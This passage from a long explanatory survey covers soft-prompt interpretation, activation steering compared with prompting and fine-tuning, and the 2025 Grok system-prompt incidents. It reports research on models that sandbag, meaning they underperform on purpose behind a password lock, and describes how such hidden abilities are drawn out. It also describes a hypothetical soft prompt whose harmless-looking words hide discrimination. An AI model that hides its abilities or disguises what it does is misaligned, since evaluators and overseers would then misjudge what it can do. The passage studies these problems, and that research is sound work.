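| Medium | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Long | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The numbers were exactly the same with and without the short prompt, including when each model had ten attempts. Eight exact ties are surprising if the models choose their tokens at random. However, the short prompt tended to delay the first mistake, which fits the idea that its influence fades.

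The medium prompt's success is poor evidence about length, because that prompt contains the key steps of the solution. It also differs for every problem, while the theorems concern one prompt for a whole task. The long prompt is the same for every problem, and it sometimes led a model to apply the method for a different problem. But every model solved at least 18 more problems with it than without a prompt, so it cannot have fixed the answer regardless of the question.

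## What a learned prompt says when it is turned into words

Anyone can read the prompts that GEPA writes, but a soft prompt is a list of vectors. The simplest way to read it is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is nearest. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that this method can produce almost any text, whatever the prompt does. One of their soft prompts makes GPT-2 grade film reviews, but its nearest words form a line of C++ code.

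### Pulling a prompt towards a chosen text

To find the nearest word, Khashabi and colleagues multiply a prompt vector entry by entry with each word's embedding, add up the products, and take the word with the highest total. To pull a soft prompt towards a text of their choice, they added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = task loss + (γ / L) · Σ ‖pᵢ − eᵢ‖²

L is the number of vectors in the prompt, pᵢ is the i-th vector, and eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th word of the chosen text. With γ = 0, this is ordinary prompt tuning. A large γ holds the vectors at the word embeddings and lowers accuracy. Setting γ to 0.01 gave a reasonable compromise on every task. Each search started at the embeddings of the chosen text.

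The frozen model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights. The 62 chosen texts were unrelated to the tasks; 32 were instructions for other tasks, and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. The table compares the resulting prompts with ordinary soft prompts of the same length. An overlap of 100 means the nearest words match the chosen text exactly.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, pulled towards unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
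|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: positive or negative film reviews | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5: film reviews in five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AGNews: topics of news articles | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj: subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC: types of question | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

Khashabi and colleagues found that learned prompts whose nearest words were nonsense lost an average of 1.4% of their accuracy relative to ordinary learned prompts. Prompts trained to stay close to a correct description of the task lost an average of 1.6%. So prompts worked no better when their nearest words described the task than when those words were nonsense.

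When the overlap isn't perfect, the changed words sometimes reveal the task. In one prompt for the five-grade reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five grades. But the same sentence could keep all its original words with only slightly lower accuracy.

### Why the nearest word reveals so little

If each word is a dot on a sheet of paper, the points nearest to each dot form a patch, and each patch contains infinitely many points. With "sheep" at (0, 0) and "goat" at (4, 0), the points (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5) both lie in the "sheep" patch. But the model calculates with the coordinates, not the nearest word. A neuron that doubles the second coordinate and then applies ReLU outputs 3 for the first point and 0 for the second, and later layers can turn that difference into different behaviour.

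Khashabi and colleagues proved that, under any measure of distance, infinitely many vectors share each word as their nearest word. The multiply-and-add score they used isn't strictly a distance, but the conclusion is similar. Doubling a vector doubles its score with every word, so the ranking of words stays the same while the input to the model changes.

Real embeddings also have many more dimensions than a sheet of paper: a GPT-2 Large vector has 1,280 entries. If a neuron's weights are all 1 or −1, moving each entry by 0.01 in the right direction changes the neuron's sum by 12.8 while moving the vector only 0.36. Tiny pixel changes can fool an image classifier for the same reason. The prompt also enters before the first layer, so every later layer can amplify the difference.

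This fits the effect of model size. On SST-2, accuracy fell by a relative 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). Longer prompts were also easier to disguise. With four vectors, the overlap with the chosen text stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was nearly complete and accuracy hardly fell.

The words nearest to a learned prompt may mostly reflect where its training began. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts that help a frozen vision-language model find objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs. Training started from the embedding of a space character, and afterwards the nearest text tokens were still close to those at the start. When the researchers left the object's name out of the request and compared the learned vectors with embeddings of image patches, the nearest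 patches showed the object. Looking up neighbours can therefore work if the list contains the right kind, but someone inspecting an unknown prompt wouldn't know which list to use.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) proposes three ways to check whether a text is a faithful reading of a soft prompt: comparing the text's embeddings with the learned vectors, the model's outputs under the two prompts, or the two prompts' performance on the task. The C++ example does well on the first check, which shows that similar embeddings alone are poor evidence of a faithful reading. The paper argues that learned prompts will be readable only if training explicitly rewards readability.

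### Real tokens that nobody can read

Restricting a prompt to real tokens doesn't solve the problem. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, write 100 texts in response to an ordinary prompt. They then searched for a different string of tokens that would make the same texts as likely as possible. At each step, they used gradients to choose possible replacements for single tokens, tried a number of them and kept the best. The search worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt.

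The difference between two prompts is measured here by how much the log probability of a text falls, on average, when the second prompt replaces the first. For "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a difference of 16.3, which means a typical text becomes about 12 million times less likely. The search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a difference of 4.4, which makes a typical text only about 80 times less likely. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it found a closer prompt than the guess itself in about 92 of 100 cases, though for some prompts it found no close match.

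That example still contains the word "stars", so a reader could guess the topic. The other tokens also matter, though they look like padding. Replacing a single token with a placeholder generally disturbed the garbled prompts more than the ordinary ones.

These strings also work on models with different weights. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of them to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers fitted the original prompts. Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself.

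Attempts to make the strings more readable didn't improve the match. Penalizing improbable wording produced a closer match than searching without the penalty for only about 30 of the 100 prompts. Removing about 15,000 tokens that don't occur in ordinary English reduced the number of strange characters but didn't significantly change the match.

A model may process two prompts differently even when they produce similar outputs. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier research finding that machine-made prompts and comparable natural text often follow distinct pathways through the layers. A garbled prompt that matches a readable one on 100 texts could therefore behave differently in untested cases.

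### Having the model describe the prompt

Since the frozen model can use a soft prompt, it may also be able to describe it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method called InSPEcT, which works in three steps:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the activations at one layer.
2. Run it again on a list of unrelated task descriptions, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", followed by a row of placeholders.
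3. Replace the placeholders' activations at a chosen layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue the text.

For a soft prompt that sorts news articles, Llama 2 wrote the correct description "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world". The best descriptions named every category. Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompts became longer and more accurate. Ramati and colleagues left TREC out of their results because both the accuracy and the descriptions were poor.

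For the five-grade film reviews, many descriptions mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that these prompts may not capture the full range of grades. But with such prompts the model labelled 55% of the "great" reviews correctly, so it can use a grade that the description leaves out.

Researchers also used InSPEcT to look for bias in soft prompts trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI are misleading clues to the answer. When such a word appeared in the description of a prompt, the model using that prompt tended to choose the answer linked to the word too often. This suggests that descriptions can reveal something about how a prompt solves its task, but the finding is a statistical tendency across many prompts and doesn't make any single description reliable.

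Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that InSPEcT's output depends heavily on which two layers are chosen. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 possible pairs, and most produce nonsense. For a soft prompt that sorts sentences by musical instrument, InSPEcT produced "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe". Ramati and colleagues wrote that task as one of the method's examples, so the model had probably copied it from the surrounding list.

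Kongsomjit and colleagues instead used LoRA to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into text. For training data, they made soft prompts for thousands of tasks and paired each with a written description of its task or a list of its categories. The table shows results for tasks outside that training data.

| Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|
| Category names recovered, tasks with five categories | 80% | 0% |
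| Word overlap with the true description, varied language tasks | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Performance when the description serves as the prompt, relative to the soft prompt | 32% | 13% |

The 32% is better than it looks, because human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, while the translations scored 0.22. Soft prompts scored about 0.7 on the same measure, so most of the loss seems to come from replacing trained vectors with any plain description. However, the translator had ten attempts per task, and Kongsomjit and colleagues kept the description that worked best on training examples.

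The translator's wrong descriptions are as fluent as its correct ones. One version described the prompt for five-grade film reviews as sorting sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". For the news prompt, it named the right topics but added "entertainment" and "health", which aren't in the dataset. The training descriptions also cover only what each task is, not how the soft prompt solves it, so a prompt that relies on a biased shortcut would probably get the same description as a fair one.

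The best results so far come from a simpler case, a single learned vector used as a new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) put such a word into the request "Give me a … answer" and trained only its embedding to make Gemma 3 4B's answers show a particular trait, such as flattery or brevity. They then asked Gemma twelve questions about the word, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to condense the replies into an instruction, and tested that instruction in place of the word.

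Averaged over seven traits, the learned words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples, and the written instructions closed 83%. The clearest failure was a learned word that makes Gemma use "like" very often. The learned word closed 103% of the gap, but its description closed only 32%. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its summary on how often Gemma wrote "like" rather than on what Gemma wrote about the learned word. That could also explain some of the successes, because Gemma's replies may have been flattering or short, and Gemini could have inferred the trait from their style.

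Similar doubts apply to the object-finding prompts. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports that the model's descriptions of these prompts, used as ordinary text prompts, matched the best prompt search tested, which scored 12.5 on a 100-point scale. The soft prompts scored 14.2. But the model also saw every training image while writing the descriptions, so they may reflect the images as much as the learned vectors.

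In *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the geometric arrangement of a prompt's vectors instead of turning them into words. One of their measures had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy. Such a measure could help predict how well a prompt works, but it doesn't identify the prompt's task.

### Reading a prompt and testing it

Khashabi and colleagues describe how a false reading of a soft prompt could do harm. In their example, a company sells a soft prompt that ranks job applicants, and reassures customers by showing them the words nearest to the prompt, which form a harmless text. But the prompt discriminates against a minority, and customers who try it on a few applications might not notice.

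A description from InSPEcT or a translator might suggest to the customers what to look for, but they would still have to test what the prompt does. If a fault affects one application in a thousand, 500 random tests will miss it about 61% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Pairs of applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name would be a better test, but someone would first have to suspect that the detail affects the result.

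An instruction prompt gives a tester more to start from, because a plain order to reject certain applicants would be visible, as was the private name in one of GEPA's prompts. But the tester can't be sure from the words alone how a model will apply them. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word that produces one-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

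A prompt can also do much more damage than its text suggests. Anyone reading the prompt that GEPA evolved to make GPT-5 Mini fail would notice the irrelevant facts, but few would guess how many wrong answers they cause.

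## Prompts compared with activation steering and retraining

The words that Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma changed the style of its answers but not its task. Operators often want this kind of change, such as a warmer tone, a different personality, more attention to one topic, or refusals of certain requests. They can write an instruction, retrain the model on examples, or use activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations.

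### How steering works

Researchers usually find a steering vector by comparing averages. To make a model cheerful, they collect cheerful answers and plain ones, run both through the model, and record the activations at one layer. They then subtract one average from the other:

w = mean(h for cheerful answers) − mean(h for plain answers)

Suppose each activation vector has two entries. Two cheerful answers give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two plain ones give (0, 3) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives w = (3, 0). The first entry remains because it varies with the tone, while the second cancels out because it varies with something else, such as the topic.

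When the model writes a new answer, the software changes the activation at that layer, usually at every token:

h′ = h + α·w

The number α is the steering strength. A plain activation of (1, 2) becomes (2.5, 2) at a strength of 0.5 and (31, 2) at a strength of 10. Most language models rescale activations to a standard length before the next layer uses them. Rescaled to length 1, the three vectors are about (0.45, 0.89), (0.78, 0.62) and (1.00, 0.06). The entry for the topic falls from 0.89 without steering to 0.06 at the highest strength, which may explain why a strongly steered model stops addressing the question.

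Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, observed this loss in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the model at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, with strengths from 1 to 20. On average, the target trait peaked at a low to moderate strength and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased, almost to zero at the highest strengths.

Vectors made from more examples could be used at higher strengths, probably because accidental differences between the positive and negative examples cancel more completely. But a wide separation between the two groups didn't predict success. Across the 50 behaviours, its correlation with the steered model's trait scores was −0.045, so an engineer has to try a vector to find out whether it works.

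### From a general attitude to an exact word

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared prompts with steering on goals at three levels of detail:

| Level | Personality | Sentiment | Language features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what to express | Autonomy | Enthusiasm | Redundancy |
| 2: how to express it | Present decisions as one's own | Celebrate | Paraphrase each point at once |
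| 3: which words to use | "self-authored" | "hooray" | "(i.e.," |

Each combination of level and domain had eight goals, for 72 in all. Each goal had 70 training questions and 30 test questions, and every question had one answer that fitted the goal and one that didn't. The models were the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

GPT-4.1 Mini gave each answer three grades from 0 to 4, for expressing the goal, following the user's request and reading fluently. Xu and colleagues combined the grades with the harmonic mean, so one low grade reduces the score more than it would with an ordinary average. Grades of 4, 4 and 1 give a score of 2 instead of 3.

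The table shows scores averaged over the three models and three domains. RePS trains a steering vector by gradient descent to favour the fitting answers. For both steering methods, Xu and colleagues picked the strength that worked best on separate validation questions.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
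| Instruction with three example pairs | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Steering, difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Steering, RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

At Level 1, RePS scored slightly higher than a plain instruction on every model. With three examples in the prompt, prompting beat RePS on Qwen and Llama and matched it on Gemma. At Level 2, steering fell moderately behind prompting. At Level 3, difference-of-means steering hardly worked, while prompts did about as well as they had on the coarse goals.

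The averaging may explain much of this. If "hooray" appears once in a 100-token answer, it contributes only about 1% of the average used to compute the vector. A constant vector also can't specify that the word should appear once, at a suitable place. Increasing the vector's strength didn't solve the problem. In the examples Xu and colleagues examined, it often spoiled the answer without producing the required word.

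The comparison covers only single questions with one goal at a time, and does not include long conversations or safety-critical behaviour. Another language model scored the responses, even at Level 3, where a text search could have checked for the word.

### Adding retraining to the comparison

Unlike *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested retraining as well as prompts and activation steering. It used two instruction-trained Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The models had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. Another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the retrained models learned from 72 example answers per concept.

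AxBench also uses a harmonic mean of three grades, but on a scale from 0 to 2. The table shows average scores over two sets of 500 concepts for each model. Full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts per set because it takes so much compute.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering, vector trained by gradient descent (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
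| Steering, difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Steering, sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The larger model followed prompts much better than the smaller one, but it gained nothing from LoRA or steering. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each of which can serve as a steering vector. The autoencoder's low score may partly reflect badly chosen features. In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with supervised data and came close to AxBench's LoRA score.

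Xu and colleagues suggest that difference-of-means steering did much worse on AxBench than on their own coarse goals because AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, which are often narrow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of these features lean towards particular tokens and miss broader ideas. Many AxBench concepts may therefore resemble Levels 2 and 3 more than Level 1.

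AxBench also tested how well each vector detects its concept in a text. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, difference-of-means vectors scored 0.942, slightly above prompting at 0.929. Vectors from a trained linear classifier scored 0.940 but were among the worst at steering, with an average steering score of 0.098. A vector that detects a concept well may therefore still be poor at making a model express it.

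The 50-behaviour study by Bas and Novak seems to show where steering has an advantage. The table gives average trait scores out of 100.

| Behaviour | Steered Llama | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception or flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

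Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. Steering's two small leads in the table are less convincing because it cut the average relevance of answers to 44 out of 100, compared with 79 and 82 for the two prompted models. Those averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that nobody would use in practice.

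The comparison also involves different models. Bas and Novak steered only Llama 3.1 8B, but one of their two prompting baselines comes from GPT-4.1, a much more capable model that also served as the judge. They report that steering increased hallucination by more than 60 points relative to prompting. If the prompted model was GPT-4.1, much of that gap could exist because GPT-4.1 is less likely to invent facts. It is unclear which model produced the other baseline, since the methods section lists Llama 3.1 8B and a figure caption lists LLaMA-2-70B. The paper also lists fine-tuning among the methods it compares but gives no results for it.

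### What an instruction does to the activations

An instruction, too, works by changing activations, and one can measure the change. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write an answer under an instruction. They then ran the same answer through the model again without the instruction and subtracted the activations at each token i:

Δᵢ = hᵢ with the instruction − hᵢ without it

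The answer is identical in the runs with and without the instruction, so the difference in activations, Δ, is due to the instruction. In this sense, prompting is a form of activation steering that the model carries out itself. When Heyman and Vandeputte instructed Llama-3.2-3B to flatter the user, Δ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. They saw the same unevenness with other traits and models. Common steering methods instead add the same vector α·w at every token.

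Heyman and Vandeputte built a steering method that can vary in the same way:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(h·v + b) · z

The vector z sets the direction of the change, while v and b determine its size from the current activation h. If h·v + b is −1 at one token and 2 at the next, the first token's activation is unchanged and the second has 2αz added to it. The researchers trained z, v and b to reproduce the activations of the prompted model, using only answers in which the prompt had worked.

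Tests of the method covered three undesirable traits: malice, flattery and hallucination. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed each trait, on a scale from 0 to 100, at the strength where each method's answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
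| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

In a single layer, varying the strength by token added between 9 and 25 points. With steering in every layer, constant vectors did almost as well as varying ones, so uneven strength can't fully explain why prompts succeed. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the appropriate tokens. Training vectors in all layers to imitate a prompt improved the results more than varying the strength did.

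The all-layer version with token-specific strength also scored higher than prompting on parts of AxBench, with 0.87 against 0.73 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.12 against 1.08 on the larger one. Its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant to the request. The 2025 finding that prompts beat every steering method therefore no longer holds, though the new method learns from prompts and requires some prompts that already work.

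Steering with a single direction can miss details in formatting instructions. For example, with "Include two sections", the direction can represent a request for several sections but not how many. Five of the twelve types of formatting instruction in the test contained such details. Prompts alone achieved 72% accuracy on average over four models. Adding a token-specific vector in one layer raised accuracy to 88% but lowered coherence from 87 to 84 out of 100. An operator who has access to the activations can therefore combine the two methods.

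### Steering a single token

An instruction enters once, before the answer, and its keys and values remain available to every later token, whereas steering normally adds its vector again at each new token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) investigated whether changing one existing token can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt.

As with a learned prefix, the head's output is a weighted average of the values at all available positions. Suppose the last token of a question has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, the other tokens together have a weight of 4 and an average value of 1, and an added prompt token has a weight of 3 and a value of 6. The output is

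(1×2 + 4×1 + 3×6) / 8 = 3

Now leave out the prompt token and steer the last token of the question until it has a weight of 4 and a value of 5. The weight is the sum of the weights of the two tokens it represents, and the value is their weighted average. The output is again

(4×5 + 4×1) / 8 = 3

Zhu and Zhu proved that a suitable steering vector exists whenever some direction changes the steered token's attention score without changing its value. A vector that works for one attending token may not work for a later one, because the later token has a different query and may assign different attention weights. They showed that the resulting error is at most proportional to the distance between the new query and a set of queries for which the vector gives no error.

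In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, measured errors grew with that distance. They also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens to imitate and, less obviously, with the number of steered tokens. The proof holds the other activations fixed and considers one layer, so it doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model generating text freely.

Zhu and Zhu applied existing steering methods only to the last token of the prompt, or to five tokens starting there. They call this Prefix Steering, although it involves no learned prefix. They tested it on two sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, with up to 32 billion weights, and on five goals: refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and giving that answer in plain text.

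Short interventions often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and they lowered the models' scores on knowledge and mathematics tests less. In one example, a model steered at a single token began its reply to a request for drug synthesis steps with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The effect could also last through a long calculation and determine the format of the final answer.

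Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so prompting for plain text has to overcome that tendency, while prompting for a box does not.

It is unclear why a brief intervention has a lasting effect. Later tokens may continue to attend to the steered token's altered keys and values. Alternatively, the first few words may shape the rest of the reply, since one that begins with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

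### Bringing out a hidden ability

For tone and topic, retraining has no clear advantage over a good prompt. The case for retraining is stronger when a model has an ability that it doesn't show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical prompts for a task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt leads to good answers. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it can't supply the capability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary.

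Greenblatt and colleagues tested ways of bringing out hidden capabilities on models they had trained to hide them. They fine-tuned the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, a model with 7 billion weights learned to copy the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the training prompts with poor answers contained a wrong password, so that the model wouldn't learn to answer well whenever the prompt contained an extra sentence.

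They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. On tasks that require long answers, such as programs or math solutions, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One demonstration is too little to teach a model to program, so the ability must have survived in the weights. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution.

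Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on poor demonstrations generated by Llama 7B, the models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level of ability, however many demonstrations they received. This would be a problem if a model were more capable than the people writing the demonstrations.

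Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, where the locked model sometimes wrote a correct program by luck. In mathematics, the locked model had learned to imitate a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reinforce.

The multiple-choice test also allows a direct comparison with prompting. Each question came with a correctly answered example, but the locked model still answered badly, while fine-tuning usually closed the gap. However, the locked model had been trained to ignore examples of this kind. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against cleverer prompts and consider the models a poor test of prompting methods.

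In the password example, retraining didn't reach anything that an input couldn't, because the password is itself an input. Retraining made the search easier. Someone guessing the password may see no improvement until the whole phrase is right, whereas gradient descent gets a useful direction from every demonstration. Inputs may also be unable to reach some targets, such as the mixture of two coins that Genewein and colleagues produced by changing weights but not with any prompt they tried. Only a change of weights stays in the model when it is run without the prompt or steering vector.

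### Why some locks resist steering

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and others, 2025) compared fine-tuning with activation steering on models that sandbag, meaning they underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning brought out the hidden abilities, but adding a steering vector did not.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trace that failure to a threshold. Suppose the model answers well only when its activation along a certain direction exceeds 5, and the locked model's value is 1. A steering vector that adds 2 brings it only to 3, so the answers don't improve. Le, Tan and Williams-King instead replace the value with one taken from a reference run in which the model answers honestly. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

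The relevant direction depended on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so a remedy for one may not work on another. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) raises the practical objection that interventions of this kind require access to the weights, and anyone with that access can already fine-tune the model.

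Someone who controls only the text has fewer options. One is to write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that this partly recovers a suppressed ability without demonstrations or training.

How easily an ability comes back depends on how it was hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues found that some very small models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier sandbagging models as easy to unlock by prompting or further training, and presents new ones trained to resist both. The recovery from a single demonstration is therefore evidence about one kind of lock, and other kinds could hide an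 ability more thoroughly.

### What an instruction leaves in place

An operator might instruct a model never to write code that breaks into computers. In the formula O ∘ f ∘ I, the instruction changes only I. It leaves f unchanged, including whatever the model learned about breaking into computers. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model still has the ability to write such code, because the same request without the instruction is a reasonable prompt and would get the model to write it.

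A user of an online service can't delete the operator's instruction but can add text after it. The model's attention is then divided between the instruction and that text. The model may still follow the instruction nearly every time, which is enough for many purposes. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the instruction.

Steering towards refusal has the same weakness, because the vector is separate from the weights. Retraining is harder to undo but doesn't necessarily remove the ability either. The password-locked models had been retrained to perform badly and still kept their skills. Greenblatt and colleagues also cite research in which safety training, and even training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, often only hid abilities that a suitable prompt could bring back.

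A safety test run with the model's instruction in place therefore measures the abilities the model shows under that instruction. To find out which abilities it has, the tester can remove the instruction and fine-tune the model on a few good demonstrations. If performance jumps after one or two examples, the model almost certainly had the ability already. If it doesn't, the model may lack the ability, or the demonstrations may have been too poor to reveal it, as Llama 7B's were.

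## System prompts in deployed assistants

A company can change how its public assistant behaves for millions of people by editing a few lines of the system prompt. The edit needs no training and can take effect with the next question. In 2025, changed instructions contributed to several public failures of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. That year, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage from a badly trained version of ChatGPT.

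### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok, xAI's assistant, replies publicly when people mention it in posts on X. In February 2025, several users noticed a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI didn't hide Grok's prompts. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said that a former OpenAI employee had made the change and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

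On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid song.

xAI explained itself late the next day, in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the X bot, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

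The statement doesn't give the wording of the change, the name of whoever made it or the time when xAI reversed it. According to Platformer, the replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them. Cheddar reported only that they appeared to have stopped by Thursday, the day after they began. The behaviour looks like the result of a prompt edit, since one topic suddenly appeared in unrelated conversations and then suddenly disappeared, but nobody outside xAI could confirm the cause. Grok also generated posts blaming "some rogue employee", but these don't confirm it, because a language model has no record of who edited its prompt unless someone puts that information in its input.

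xAI kept the promise that outsiders could check most easily, and the xAI page on GitHub lists a public collection of prompts for the chat assistant and the X bot. The internal checks are another matter. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sent in July, lawmakers were still asking which ones the company had put in place. By then Grok had failed again.

### Sixteen hours in July

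On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two days later, the company added lines to the published prompt, including instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *The Verge* quoted the added lines in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of its Nazi references came without prompting from users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The table lists the events in order, in Pacific time.

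| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, 4:01 p.m. | xAI adds lines to the published prompt | Public files |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code update starts adding old instructions to the X bot's prompt | xAI's statement |
| 8 July, morning | xAI staff notice the replies and start investigating | xAI's statement |
| 8 July, about 3 p.m. | xAI disables the bot, 16 hours after the update | xAI's statement; the text replies also stopped in public |
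| 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and explains the cause | Public posts |

xAI's explanation was the third in four days. On the evening of 8 July, as PolitiFact reported, the Grok account called its posts an error "from an earlier model iteration". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI's statement of 11 July instead blamed code that ran before the model received its input, and said the fault was independent of the language model itself. The code had appended a set of outdated instructions to the prompt.

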